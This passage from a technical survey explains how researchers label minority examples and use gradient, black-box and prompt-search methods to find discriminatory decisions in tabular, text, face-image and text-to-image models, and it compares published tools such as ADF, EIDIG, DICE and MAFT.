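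Developers can save effort by choosing which records to label. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the data, so finding 100 of them would take about 8,600 labels on randomly chosen images. The class labels already show which images contain waterbirds, and if 5% of those are on land, labelling 2,000 of them is enough. Labelling only the images that a first network got wrong would be faster still. The resulting sample is acceptable for building a training set but useless for measuring accuracy, because it leaves out the minority images that the network got right.

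Some methods can correct a network without group labels. In *NeuronTune*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) look for neurons that are more active when the network is wrong. If a neuron's median activity is 0.9 on the waterbirds that the network misclassifies and 0.2 on those it gets right, the difference is positive, so they set the neuron's output to zero and retrain the last layer. They also choose between versions of the network by the total size of these differences. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.2% on Waterbirds and 83.1% on CelebA. When they used the training data instead of held-out data to find the neurons, the results fell to 78.0% and 58.5%. The method learns from mistakes on new examples, so the held-out data must include cases where the shortcut fails. The developer still needs some group labels to check whether it worked.

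#### When validation data lack the minority group

In all these methods, the developer uses validation data to make choices such as when to stop training. If that data has only two minority images, the measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that is right 40% of the time gets both images right 16% of the time. If the developer compares 20 such networks and their results are independent, the chance that at least one scores 100% is 97%. The developer may then choose that network over one with a true accuracy of 80%, which misses at least one of the two images 36% of the time.

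If the validation data contains no minority examples, the developer can only choose between versions of the network by average accuracy, which favours the shortcut. In one configuration that combined Just Train Twice with the penalty from *BiasFlow*, the version with the best average accuracy on validation data had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Choosing by worst-group accuracy raised this to 73.9%.

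Automatic labelling can't reliably fill the gap. Delzer and Bender tried a technique that sorts images by which parts influenced the network's decision. It found the groups almost perfectly when the shortcut was background brightness, but on the CelebA hair task it sorted faces by background colour instead of sex. Cross-validation, which uses every record for validation in turn, would have raised the number of minority validation images from 2 to 10. That is still too few to tell a good network from a poor one, so the developer has to collect more minority examples before tuning.

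## Using gradients to search tabular data for unfair decisions

When a group has too few real records, a tester can construct new ones and run the flip test on them, provided the network takes the protected attribute as an input. Deciding which records to test is difficult because there are so many possibilities. A table with 13 attributes and ten values for each allows 10 trillion records, and a program that tested a million per second would need almost four months to test them all. One medical survey that researchers use in these experiments has 137 attributes, which would allow more than 10⁴¹ records even if each had only two values.

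### Random and symbolic searches

The simplest approach is to pick records at random. *Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) introduced THEMIS, a tool that can test any program that makes decisions. It generates random records, runs the flip test on each, and reports the share that fail. This can reveal discrimination that approval rates hide. If a lender's program refuses some applicants because they are Black and the same number because they are White, the two effects cancel out in the approval rates, but all of these applicants fail the flip test.

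THEMIS also saves work when there are several protected attributes. A record that fails when only race changes also fails when race and age may both change. If the share of records that fail on race alone exceeds the tester's limit, the share for every combination that includes race does too, so THEMIS can skip those combinations. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou report that such shortcuts reduce the number of tests by a factor of 100 to 1,000. They tried the tool on 20 programs, and some that used methods for removing discrimination still failed on up to 98% of the records in part of their input range.

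Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of how common failures are, but it finds few examples when failures are rare. In one network trained on the Adult census data, 3.14% of random records get a different decision when sex changes, so testing 1,000 random records finds about 31 failures.

*Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) presented AEQUITAS, a tool that samples inputs at random, then searches near each discriminatory one by making small changes to its unprotected attributes. It picks which attribute to change at random, and raises the probability of picking attributes that have led to new discriminatory inputs. In the paper's tests, up to 70% of the inputs it generated were discriminatory. However, AEQUITAS uses the same probabilities for every record, which works badly if working hours matter most near one record and occupation near another.

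Symbolic Generation (SG), which *Fairway* (2020) credits to researchers at IBM in India, adapts the search to each record by approximating the model near that record with a small decision tree. If the record follows the path "more than 12 years of education and more than 40 hours of work a week", SG might reverse the second condition to "40 hours or fewer". A constraint solver then finds values for a new record that meets the revised conditions. Building the tree and solving the conditions take time, and the tree may approximate a neural network poorly.

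### How ADF works

In *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020) used the network's gradients to guide the search. Their tool, Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF), is a white-box method, meaning that it needs access to the network's weights. The later paper by Zhang and colleagues, the source of the toy network in the first section, describes the algorithm in full and extends it to text.

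ADF works in two phases. The global phase looks for discriminatory pairs in different parts of the data:

1. It groups similar training records into clusters and takes seeds, the records from which the search starts, from each cluster in turn.
2. It runs the flip test on the seed with every other value of the protected attribute. If any decision changes, it saves the record and goes to the next seed.
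3. Otherwise, it picks the version whose output differs most from the original's. This is the record's twin. For sex there is only one possible twin, but for age in nine bands there are eight.
4. It computes the gradient of the loss for both twins. Wherever the two gradients have the same sign for an unprotected attribute, it moves that attribute by one step in the direction that raises the loss. It makes the same changes to both twins, so they still differ only in the protected attribute.
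5. It clips any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value, then returns to the flip test. After ten rounds without success, it gives up on the seed.

If the network classifies the record correctly, raising the loss moves both twins towards the decision boundary, which separates the records the network accepts from those it refuses. One twin is usually closer to the boundary and may cross it first. The rule about signs mainly brings both twins to the boundary. It doesn't directly make their outputs as different as possible, which Zhang and colleagues say is the goal.

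In the paper's example, the seed is a man in the Adult data who works 40 hours a week and whose country of origin is missing. Changing his sex does not change the decision. ADF raises his hours to 41 and changes three other attributes by one step each. It also lowers his country code from 100, which stands for a missing value, to 99, and clipping reduces this to 39, the highest valid code. The new record fails the flip test because changing the sex now changes the decision.

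The local phase looks for more pairs near each one the global phase found. To keep the twins on opposite sides of the boundary, it prefers attributes that have little effect on the output. For each unprotected attribute, it adds the absolute values of the two twins' gradients and takes the reciprocal. Dividing these reciprocals by their total gives the probability of choosing each attribute. ADF then moves the chosen attribute one step up or down at random and repeats the flip test. In the same example, working hours have a 61% probability of being chosen. Lowering them from 41 back to 40 gives another discriminatory pair.

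### A worked search

Suppose a model computes the score

s = 0.5a + 0.2b + 0.3g − 1

and accepts anyone with s ≥ 0. The protected attribute g is 0 or 1, a runs from 0 to 2, and b runs from 0 to 4. The table shows the decisions for each pair of twins.

| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a = 0 | Both refused | Both refused | Both refused | Both refused | **Different** |
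| a = 1 | Both refused | **Different** | **Different** | Both accepted | Both accepted |
| a = 2 | Both accepted | Both accepted | Both accepted | Both accepted | Both accepted |

The search starts at a = 0, b = 2, where the twins score −0.6 and −0.3 and the model refuses both. The score rises with a and b for both twins, so all the gradients have the same sign and ADF raises both attributes by 1. The twins now score 0.1 and 0.4, so both have crossed the boundary and the search has missed the pairs in between. If the correct label for this seed is "refuse", ADF will keep raising the loss and move further from the boundary.

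Raising only a would have given scores of −0.1 and 0.2, making the pair discriminatory. Clipping could have produced the same result by accident if the highest permitted value of b had been 2.

The twins get different decisions when 0.5a + 0.2b is at least 0.7 but less than 1. This band is 0.3 wide because g changes the score by 0.3, while ADF's step changes the score by 0.7. A smaller effect from the protected attribute makes the band narrower and easier for a search to step over.

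Starting from the pair at a = 1, b = 2, the local phase adds the twins' gradients to get 1.0 for a and 0.4 for b. The reciprocals are 1 and 2.5, so it chooses b 71% of the time. Of the four possible moves, only lowering b to 1 gives another pair. The chance of success is therefore 36%, compared with 25% if the search chose a and b with equal probability.

### What ADF found

Zhang and colleagues tested ADF on six-layer networks trained on three datasets: Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing, which contains more than 45,000 records of customers of a Portuguese bank. ADF and AEQUITAS each had 1,000 attempts in the global phase, or 600 for German Credit, and then 1,000 local attempts for each success. The results were:

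| Dataset and protected attribute | Global successes, AEQUITAS | Global successes, ADF | All discriminatory inputs, AEQUITAS | All discriminatory inputs, ADF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, age | 101 | 658 | 6,045 | 256,980 |
| Adult, race | 95 | 456 | 4,737 | 139,179 |
| Adult, sex | 37 | 334 | 2,930 | 47,644 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 43 | 872 | 8,949 | 364,758 |
| German Credit, age | 175 | 594 | 38,479 | 233,664 |
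| German Credit, sex | 47 | 451 | 4,996 | 73,497 |

On average, ADF found 25 times as many discriminatory inputs as AEQUITAS. An average of 40.89% of the distinct records ADF generated were discriminatory, compared with 18.22% for AEQUITAS.

ADF finds more unfair inputs than AEQUITAS mostly because of its global phase. For sex in the Adult data, ADF found 16 times as many inputs in total. It had nine times as many successful seeds but found only 1.8 times as many inputs per successful seed.

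The global comparison favours ADF because ADF can run up to ten flip tests per attempt, while AEQUITAS draws one random record. At the measured failure rates for random records, ten random draws per attempt would have succeeded in about 270 of 1,000 attempts for sex in the Adult data and about 640 for race, compared with 334 and 456 for ADF. On Bank Marketing, they would have succeeded about 380 times, while ADF succeeded 872 times. Gradients therefore helped greatly on Bank Marketing, but on Adult much of ADF's global lead could come from the extra tests.

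The evidence for gradients is more consistent in the local phase. Zhang and colleagues gave three tools the same seeds and 1,000 attempts per seed. For sex in the Adult data, ADF found an average of 321 discriminatory inputs per seed, compared with 210 for SG and 189 for AEQUITAS. Across all six cases, ADF found about 2.5 times as many as AEQUITAS and 1.3 times as many as SG.

ADF was also faster. It took 79 seconds to find 1,000 discriminatory inputs for sex in the Adult data, while AEQUITAS took 158 seconds and SG took 2,128. SG's main weakness was speed. In 500 seconds it generated 1,482 distinct records, while ADF generated 22,977, though a similar share were discriminatory (19% for SG and 18% for ADF).

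### Faster gradients: EIDIG

*Efficient White-Box Fairness Testing through Gradient Search* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) presents EIDIG, a tool that keeps ADF's two phases but changes how the search uses gradients. *MAFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes EIDIG's algorithm in detail.

In the global phase, EIDIG uses momentum: it adds half of the accumulated gradient to each new gradient. If an attribute's accumulated gradient is 0.4 and its new gradient is −0.1, the total is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1. The total is still positive, so the search continues in the same direction instead of reversing at a small irregularity. In the local phase, EIDIG updates the attribute probabilities only every five steps, because one small step rarely changes them much.

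EIDIG also takes the gradient of the network's output instead of the loss, which saves part of the computation. It always lowers the network's confidence in its current decision, so it moves the record toward the decision boundary even if that decision is wrong. ADF's published algorithm uses the true label, so it pushes a misclassified record away from the boundary. EIDIG can still overshoot. In the worked example, it would cross the boundary, jump back to the seed, then jump forward again, without ever landing on a discriminatory pair.

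Zhang, Zhang and Zhang report that EIDIG generated 19.11% more discriminatory inputs than the best earlier method and was 121.49% faster. The increase in speed is better supported than the increase in inputs. Wang and colleagues compared EIDIG with ADF on 14 combinations of dataset and protected attribute and found no statistically significant difference in how many inputs the two methods generated.

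### Searching from inside the network: NeuronFair

*NeuronFair* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) bases its search on the network's hidden layers. It runs many pairs of twins through the network and measures how much each neuron's activity changes, on average, when the protected attribute changes. It then picks the layer with the largest changes and labels the most sensitive neurons in that layer as "biased". The search uses gradients to increase the difference between the twins' activity in these neurons. It also includes a random 5% of the layer's neurons, and picks a new 5% from time to time so that it doesn't keep finding similar records.

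The gradient passes through fewer layers this way, so it is less likely to shrink to almost nothing. With sex as the protected attribute in the Adult data, NeuronFair found 122,370 discriminatory inputs, compared with 57,386 for EIDIG and 33,365 for ADF. NeuronFair took 122 seconds to find 1,000, compared with 156 for EIDIG and 298 for ADF.

Zheng and colleagues also report that NeuronFair's discriminatory inputs activated all 24 biased neurons in one network, while ADF's activated 15 and EIDIG's 18. NeuronFair's search targets those neurons, so the result is weak evidence that it finds kinds of discrimination that the other tools miss.

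### Counting distinct outcomes: DICE

A flip test has only two results, so it can't guide a search toward inputs that are close to failing. It also doesn't distinguish a record whose score is slightly sensitive to race from one whose score depends heavily on race, sex and age. Monjezi, Tan and colleagues (2023) use a finer measure in a tool called DICE, described in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks*.

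DICE runs a record with every combination of protected values. For Adult, two sexes, five races and nine age bands make 90 versions. It groups versions whose scores differ by no more than 0.025, and counts the groups, k. The amount of protected information in the score is

log₂ k

bits. If all versions of a person get nearly the same score, k is 1 and the result is 0 bits. Four distinct scores give 2 bits, and 16 give 4 bits.

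In the global phase, DICE takes two versions from the largest group and uses their gradients to change the unprotected attributes so that the group may split. In the local phase, it tries to move the lowest and highest groups further apart. After an hour on the Adult network, the largest number of distinct outcomes for one record rose from about 14 to about 36, out of a possible 40. Only about six of the 230,593 test inputs DICE generated reached the highest number, so a developer can start with those.

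A high count doesn't always mean decisions differ. A network that refuses everyone with a score below 0.5 would refuse all 16 versions of a person if their scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.45. The count measures how sensitive the score is, so the tester still has to check whether any decision changes.

Monjezi and colleagues gave DICE and three earlier tools 15 minutes each and counted ordinary discriminatory inputs, those where the decision does change. The numbers, in thousands, were:

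| Dataset and protected attribute | AEQUITAS | ADF | NeuronFair | DICE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult, age | 8.8 | 21.6 | 21.8 | 112 |
| Adult, race | 13.2 | 24.1 | 25.9 | 107 |
| Adult, sex | 10.4 | 18.2 | 21.6 | 79.0 |
| Bank Marketing, age | 11.0 | 7.9 | 9.2 | 47.4 |
| German Credit, age | 8.4 | 13.4 | 12.9 | 78.7 |
| German Credit, sex | 8.2 | 14.3 | 12.9 | 62.6 |

DICE found several times as many discriminatory records as any other tool. Monjezi and colleagues think this is because its finer measure gives the search useful feedback at every step. On average, 78% of the records from DICE's local phase were discriminatory, compared with 33% for ADF.

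With equal time, the earlier tools performed much more similarly than in their developers' own tests. ADF's lead over AEQUITAS for sex in the Adult data shrank from 16 times to 1.8 times, and AEQUITAS found more unfair inputs than ADF on Bank Marketing. NeuronFair's lead over ADF shrank from 3.7 times to 1.2 times. For testers with a fixed amount of computing time, this comparison is more useful than the totals in the earlier papers. However, DICE's lead also comes from a test by its developers.

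### Estimating gradients from outputs: MAFT

An auditor often can't see a network's weights. Wang and colleagues built MAFT for this black-box case, in which the tester can only submit records and read the answers. MAFT follows the same steps as EIDIG but estimates the gradient instead of computing it exactly. For attribute i, the estimate is

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)) / h

where f is the network's output probability, h is the size of the change, and eᵢ means that only attribute i changes. For the function f(x) = x² at x = 2, a change of 0.001 gives an estimate of 4.001, close to the true slope of 4.

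In theory, a smaller h gives a more accurate estimate, but rounding errors ruin the estimate if h is too small. In the experiments, MAFT did worse than ADF when h was 0.000001 or less, and its success rate fell when h was 10. Wang and colleagues recommend h = 1 for attributes coded as whole numbers, which is also the search's step size.

Across the 14 test cases, MAFT found 5.58% more discriminatory inputs than EIDIG but was 15.91% slower. Neither difference was statistically significant. A tester who can see a network's output probabilities therefore loses little by not having its weights. MAFT found almost 15 times as many discriminatory inputs as AEQUITAS, another black-box tool, though AEQUITAS was faster.

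The main drawback is the number of queries. Each gradient for a 13-attribute record needs 14 answers, so a global step for two twins needs 28. For the medical survey with 137 attributes, it needs 276. MAFT can submit all the changed records together, which saves time, but a company that charges for each query would still charge for all of them. With h = 1, the queries already include both twins with each attribute raised by one, so the tester can run a flip test on each changed pair by comparing its two answers, with no extra queries. In the worked example, this would find the pair at a = 1, b = 2 without taking a step.

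MAFT works less well if the network returns only a decision. Wang and colleagues suggest treating the decision as a probability of 0 or 1, but they call this a coarse solution. Most small changes to an input leave the decision the same, so most of the estimated gradients would be zero.

### A search before the real model exists: FairLint-DL

*FairLint-DL* (Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari, 2026) applies the search even earlier, before a developer has trained the intended model. In the code editor Visual Studio Code, which the tool extends, the developer right-clicks a data file and selects the label and the protected attributes. The tool then trains a small stand-in network with five hidden layers and searches it for discrimination. On Adult, training took about 77 seconds and the analysis about 12.

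The search uses gradients to raise a score called quantitative individual discrimination (QID), then adds random noise to the unprotected attributes to find similar records nearby. The score is

QID(x) = −Σ P̄(y | x) log₂ P̄(y | x)

where P̄(y | x) is the probability of label y, averaged over all versions of the record with different protected values. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari count a record as discriminatory if the score exceeds 0.1 bits. By this measure, 96.0% of 500 test records from Adult were discriminatory, and they conclude that the network changes its prediction for nearly everyone when protected attributes change.

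That conclusion doesn't follow, because the formula also measures how unsure the network is. If every version of a person gets a probability of 0.5, the score is the maximum, 1 bit, even though changing the protected attributes has no effect. Any record with an average probability between about 1.3% and 98.7% exceeds the threshold.

In the German Credit results, all 200 test records counted as discriminatory, with an average score of 0.935 bits. But the protected attributes made little difference, since the lowest probability for any version of a person averaged 94% of the highest. The stand-in network was only 68.5% accurate, and its predictions were probably uncertain for most people. On Adult, the lowest probability averaged 58% of the highest, which is better evidence that protected attributes affect the output.

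A simple correction is to subtract the average uncertainty of the separate predictions. Two versions that both give a probability of 0.5 then score 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and two that give 0.1 and 0.9 score 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

Even with a better score, the results apply to the stand-in rather than the model the developer will use. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari acknowledge this and have not yet compared the stand-in with other kinds of model. The tool can give an early warning about a dataset, but the developer still has to search the finished network.

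### Setting up a search

A step of 1 is natural for attributes coded as whole numbers. Zhang and colleagues say that finding a good step size for other data may take further research. A large step can jump over discriminatory pairs, and a small one may not reach the boundary within ten rounds. If both twins cross the boundary in the same step, the tester can go back and make the same changes one attribute at a time, running a flip test after each. This adds at most one test per attribute, and it would have found a discriminatory pair in the worked example.

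The choice of seeds also affects how many discriminatory inputs a search finds. In *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022) train a second model on the same data with the protected attributes altered, for example with men recorded as women and women as men. Records on which the two models disagree are likely to be discriminatory. After confirming this with a flip test, they select a varied set of these records as seeds. These seeds raised the average number of discriminatory inputs found by AEQUITAS, SG, ADF and EIDIG from 1,803 to 3,038. The method needs the training data and enough computing power to train the model again. A tester without these can still choose seeds from every group of interest, so that the search doesn't overlook a small group.

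#### Vanishing gradients

A search can stall when the network is very confident, because the gradient of the usual loss is then close to zero. ADF's global phase uses only the gradient's sign, so a tiny gradient is still useful, but a computer may round it to exactly zero, which leaves ADF with no direction to follow. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the probability itself rounds to 1 once the score it is computed from exceeds about 17.

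The simplest solution, which ADF's algorithm allows, is to take the gradient of that score before the network converts it into a probability. This doesn't help where the score itself is flat, as can happen when many neurons output zero. In that case the tester can estimate the gradient with whole steps, as MAFT does, because a whole step may reach beyond the flat region. The local phase divides by the gradients, and adding a small constant to each one prevents division by zero.

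#### Categorical columns

Gradients treat every input as a quantity, but many columns contain categories. If clerks are coded as 3 and farmers as 4, a gradient that points towards a higher code is a poor predictor of what would happen if a clerk became a farmer. ADF's move from a missing country to country 39 has the same problem.

Many networks use one-hot coding instead, with a separate column for each category that contains 1 if the person belongs to it and 0 otherwise. Changing these columns independently can give someone two occupations or none. Such data can also be hard to search. On a version of COMPAS with 400 columns, ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair all had success rates below 2.5%, and NeuronFair found fewer discriminatory inputs than the other two. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the sparse coding made the gradients less effective.

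A better method is to change two columns together, setting the old category to 0 and the new one to 1. The estimated effect is the gradient for the new category minus the gradient for the old one. If the gradients are 0.2 for clerk and 0.7 for manager, changing a clerk to a manager should raise the output by about 0.5. HotFlip, a method for attacking text classifiers, uses the same calculation. The estimate is approximate because changing a category is a large step. For a column with a few dozen categories, the tester can run both twins with every category and compare the decisions.

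## Using gradients to probe text, image and language models

A gradient search needs an input that can change in small steps. This is possible with numbers in a table but not with text, because no word lies halfway between two others. A text network first converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways. The gradient shows how the output would change if those numbers changed. In the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, each embedding has 50 numbers and the vocabulary has 400,000 words, so moving an embedding a short way along the gradient almost always leads to a point that matches no word.

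Words also depend on their neighbours more than table columns do. Raising someone's working hours from 40 to 41 leaves a valid record, but swapping a random word into a sentence usually produces nonsense. Protected attributes are harder to find too, because text has no column for religion. Zhang and colleagues had to list the words that name a religion, race, ethnicity or country, with 160 values for country alone. The flip test then replaces such a word with each alternative on its list. Matching words to a list does not separate "black" the colour from "Black" the race. Words such as "actress" also reveal a person's sex, and Zhang and colleagues accept that nobody could list them all.

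### How ADF picks a real word

Zhang and colleagues extended ADF, their search tool for tabular data, to text by letting it replace a word only with one of the ten most similar words in the vocabulary. As with tabular data, the search works on pairs of inputs, in this case two comments that differ only in a protected word. The researchers tried two ways of choosing the replacement.

One way, sign matching, comes from an earlier attack on text networks. ADF finds the unprotected word for which the twins' gradients differ most in any one of the 50 embedding numbers. It then checks which of these numbers each of the ten candidates would raise or lower, and picks the candidate whose changes best match the signs of the gradient.

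The other way adapts HotFlip, the attack that also suggested how to handle categorical columns. ADF considers every unprotected word with all ten of its candidates, and estimates how much each substitution would change the difference between the twins:

|(g − g′) · (c − x)|

Here x and c are the embeddings of the current word and the candidate, and g and g′ are the twins' gradients for that word. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with g = (0.5, −0.2), g′ = (0.1, 0.2) and c − x = (0.3, −0.5). The estimate is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.32. ADF makes the substitution with the largest estimate. A comment with 80 unprotected words needs 800 estimates per round. A round took 3.95 seconds on average, compared with 0.83 seconds for sign matching.

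Zhang and colleagues illustrate the search with a Wikipedia discussion comment that a network has to label as toxic or not. The writer objects that a list would help racists, and mentions two minority groups. Replacing the first group's name with each of the other ethnicities tested did not change the label. ADF found that the second group's name had the most influence and replaced it with the name of a third minority. After that change, replacing the first group's name did change the label. ADF's local phase then replaced "many" with "several" and found another discriminatory pair.

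The ten candidate substitutes for the minority's name included "Nazis". Words with similar embeddings occur in similar contexts but may differ in meaning. The flip test still works because both twins contain the same substitute, but a person has to check that the new comment makes sense.

### Results against random substitution

Zhang and colleagues tested four recurrent networks (an older design that reads text one word at a time) on comments from Wikipedia and from a competition run by Jigsaw and Google. Across four protected attributes, about 5% of the original comments failed the flip test without any other change. Among the rest, random substitution produced a discriminatory pair for 4%, sign matching for 16% and HotFlip for 38%.

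Most of this gain comes from using gradients rather than from comparing twins. Ordinary versions of the two attacks, which push a comment towards the decision boundary without using its twin, succeeded for 14% and 32% of comments.

After the local phase, ADF with sign matching had found 2.7 times as many discriminatory comments as random substitution, mainly because it had more comments to start from. When a comment failed the flip test, so did 92% of ADF's small rewordings of it and 83% of the random ones. Random substitution took slightly less time on average to find 5,000 discriminatory comments, because computing gradients through a recurrent network is slow. Gradients therefore helped ADF find unfair decisions in a wider range of comments, but did not make the search faster.

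### Changing one attribute of a face

A photograph of a face has no column for sex or skin colour, and a tester can't change these attributes by adjusting a few pixels. One solution is to use a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a realistic image. Moving the code in a suitable direction gradually changes the face, ideally in only one attribute.

*Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) applies this idea to a network that detects smiles. For each attribute labelled in the CelebA photographs, the researchers estimated a direction d from 800 latent codes of faces with the attribute and 800 without it. They added λd to a face's code, with λ between −1 and 1, and recorded how the smile score changed. Looking younger or wearing make-up should not affect whether someone is smiling, so a changed decision suggests the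 network relies on something irrelevant.

The main difficulty is that one direction can change several attributes. For example, the direction for heavy make-up sometimes also altered other facial characteristics, so the tester can't be sure which change affected the score. This can happen when attributes occur together in the generator's training data.

*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) reduces the problem by controlling several attributes at once. The researchers found the directions by training linear models to predict attributes from the latent codes of StyleGAN2, a public face generator. They then produced grids of faces called transects. One five-by-five grid varies skin tone along one side and hair length along the other, so a tester can examine combinations of the two.

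Researchers made the directions perpendicular to keep hair length steady while skin tone changes. Suppose the skin tone direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the hair length direction is (0, 1). Subtracting the overlap, 0.6 × (0, 1), leaves (0.8, 0), which no longer moves the code along the hair direction. This removes only the overlap that a linear model can detect, so people still have to check the faces.

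A tester with access to the weights of both networks can add gradients to this method. If G is the generator and f the network under test, the chain rule gives the rate at which the score changes along an attribute direction:

∇_z f(G(z)) · d

The tester can calculate this rate for many faces and generate full series only for those with the highest rates. As with tabular records, the rate holds only near each face, so a low rate does not prove that a larger change would have no effect.

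### How small a change alters the decision

Gradients can also show how close each group's photographs are to receiving a different decision, without changing anyone's apparent sex or race. *Fairness Through Robustness* (Nanda, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) defines robustness bias as a difference between groups in their distance from the decision boundary. In its toy example, a classifier gets every point right, so the groups have equal error rates, but a small perturbation can change the decision for 70% of one group and only 30% of the other.

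For a linear classifier with score w·x + b, the distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. If w = (3, 4) and the score is 2, the distance is 2/5 = 0.4. A neural network's boundary is curved, and finding the exact distance is impractical. Nanda and colleagues therefore used two gradient-based attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. A successful attack gives an upper limit on the distance, because the boundary can't be further away than the altered image.

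They also used randomised smoothing, which averages the network's answers over many noisy copies of an image. This gives a radius within which the averaged classifier's answer very probably stays the same, but the radius does not apply to the original network.

These estimates were checked against exact distances for logistic regression, a linear model, using 151 groups that included both groups of people and image categories such as types of object. Both attacks correctly identified whether a group was more or less robust than the others in 83% of cases, compared with 67% for smoothing. The attacks are therefore better evidence than smoothing of which group is at a disadvantage.

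Nanda and colleagues trained five common image networks to predict age in five bands on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. In all five networks, photographs of Black people tended to be less robust than others, and photographs of Asian people more robust. Other gaps differed between networks, so they depended on the model as well as the data. Some gaps were present after a single pass through the face data because the networks had started from ImageNet weights. Further training did not always remove these gaps.

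#### What a robustness gap shows

A robustness gap means that an attacker could change the network's decisions more easily for one group than for another. Decisions for the less robust group may also be less reliable when a camera is poor or an image is heavily compressed. However, the attacks search for the most damaging perturbation, which ordinary noise rarely resembles. A developer worried about poor cameras should add realistic noise to the test photographs and compare the groups' error rates.

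The gap doesn't show that the network uses race, or that it currently makes worse decisions for anyone. If more of the Black people in a test set happened to be close to 40, where one age band ends and another begins, even an excellent age classifier would place them nearer the boundary. Corbett-Davies and Goel raise the same objection to error rates, which depend on how many borderline cases each group contains.

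Nanda and colleagues' summary score also mixes robustness with accuracy. For each distance τ, they calculate the share of a group that is both correctly classified and further than τ from the boundary, then combine these shares over all distances. Suppose the network is right for 80% of one group and 60% of another, and half of the correctly classified people in each group lie beyond τ. The shares are 40% and 30%, although the correct decisions are equally robust. Testers can avoid this by dividing by the number of correctly classified people, as Nanda and colleagues do in their formal definition of robustness bias.

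### Prompts that skew generated images

A tester can measure how often the people in a text-to-image model's images are men or women, and search for prompts that make the balance very uneven. This works even though a prompt such as "a picture of a doctor" has no single correct image. The search is informative only if the prompts don't mention sex.

Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, do this with a method called Bias-Guided Prompt Search. A language model writes the prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with instructions not to mention the person's sex. At each step, the program scores about 100 possible continuations and keeps the best ten. The score is

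log P(s) + λ log p̄

where P(s) is the probability that the language model gives to the text so far, and p̄ is the estimated probability that the image will show, say, a man. To estimate p̄, simple classifiers read the image model's internal activations halfway through generation, and the program averages their answers over ten random starting points.

The weight λ balances natural wording against bias. Suppose one continuation has log P(s) = −2 and p̄ = 0.5, and a less natural one has log P(s) = −4 and p̄ = 0.8. With λ = 1 (and natural logarithms), the scores are −2.7 and −4.2, so the more natural continuation scores higher. With λ = 10, they are −8.9 and −6.2, and the more biased one has the higher score.

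The search needs access to the image model's activations but doesn't use gradients. It takes about 20,000 evaluations of the image model per prompt, or 2.4 minutes on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip.

#### How far the search skewed the images

Plitsis and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two versions debiased by other researchers. One has a retrained text encoder, and the other, DiffLens, adjusts the model's activations while it generates an image. The table shows the percentage of images with a person of the target sex, after prompts that revealed that sex were removed. The last row uses λ = 100.

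| Source of prompts | Original, men | Original, women | Retrained, men | Retrained, women | DiffLens, men | DiffLens, women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model, neutral instructions | 69 | 27 | 59 | 36 | 44 | 56 |
| Language model, told to favour the target sex subtly | 85 | 46 | 73 | 41 | 46 | 65 |
| Bias-Guided Prompt Search | 91 | 66 | 76 | 42 | 67 | 71 |

The search had the largest effect where ordinary instructions had failed, such as in getting the original model to produce images of women and DiffLens to produce images of men. It also raised the share of Black people in the original model's images from 6% to 27%, but had little or no effect on that share in the debiased models' images.

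The successful prompts often added details about clothing, objects or mood. Words about technology and concentration tended to produce images of men, and words about crafts, books and emotions tended to produce images of women. Some of these details, such as a dress, come close to stating the person's sex, and one published example contains a female pronoun. The filter removed 16% or 17% of the prompts for the original model because they revealed the target sex. The percentages therefore measure how far carefully chosen wording can push the model, and typical users may see much less bias.

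The search lost its advantage over simple instructions on two newer models, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5. On Flux, prompts from a language model told to subtly favour men produced men in 81% of images, compared with at most 68% for the search. The simple instructions also did better for women on Flux, and for both sexes on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Plitsis and colleagues had limited computing power, so they used only one random starting point on these models, which may have weakened the search. Simple instructions are still worth trying first because they need much less computation.

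#### Why gradient search gave poor prompts

Plitsis and colleagues compared their method, Bias-Guided Prompt Search, with PEZ, which uses gradients to optimise the prompt directly. PEZ moves the prompt's embeddings in the direction that raises the classifier's score, then has to convert them back to the nearest real tokens. ADF has the same problem, but PEZ isn't restricted to words that fit the sentence. Its prompts were mostly strings of unrelated words. Their perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model, was roughly 17 to 26 times that of prompts from Bias-Guided Prompt Search.

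PEZ's objective also doesn't penalise naming the attribute, so a prompt can produce pictures of men simply by asking for men. Between 93% and 100% of its prompts revealed the target sex. For race the share was only 4% to 45%, but the prompts were just as unreadable. The race prompts also failed on the original model, where those meant to produce Black people did so in only 4% of images. Bias-Guided Prompt Search avoids much of this because the language model proposes real words in a sensible order and has instructions not to name the attribute.

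### Matched names in language models

Large language models can make decisions about people from written documents, so a tester can run a flip test by changing the name on a résumé. The test doesn't require gradients or access to the weights. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used real résumés from information technology workers and varied the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. They asked each model whether to interview the candidate and included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

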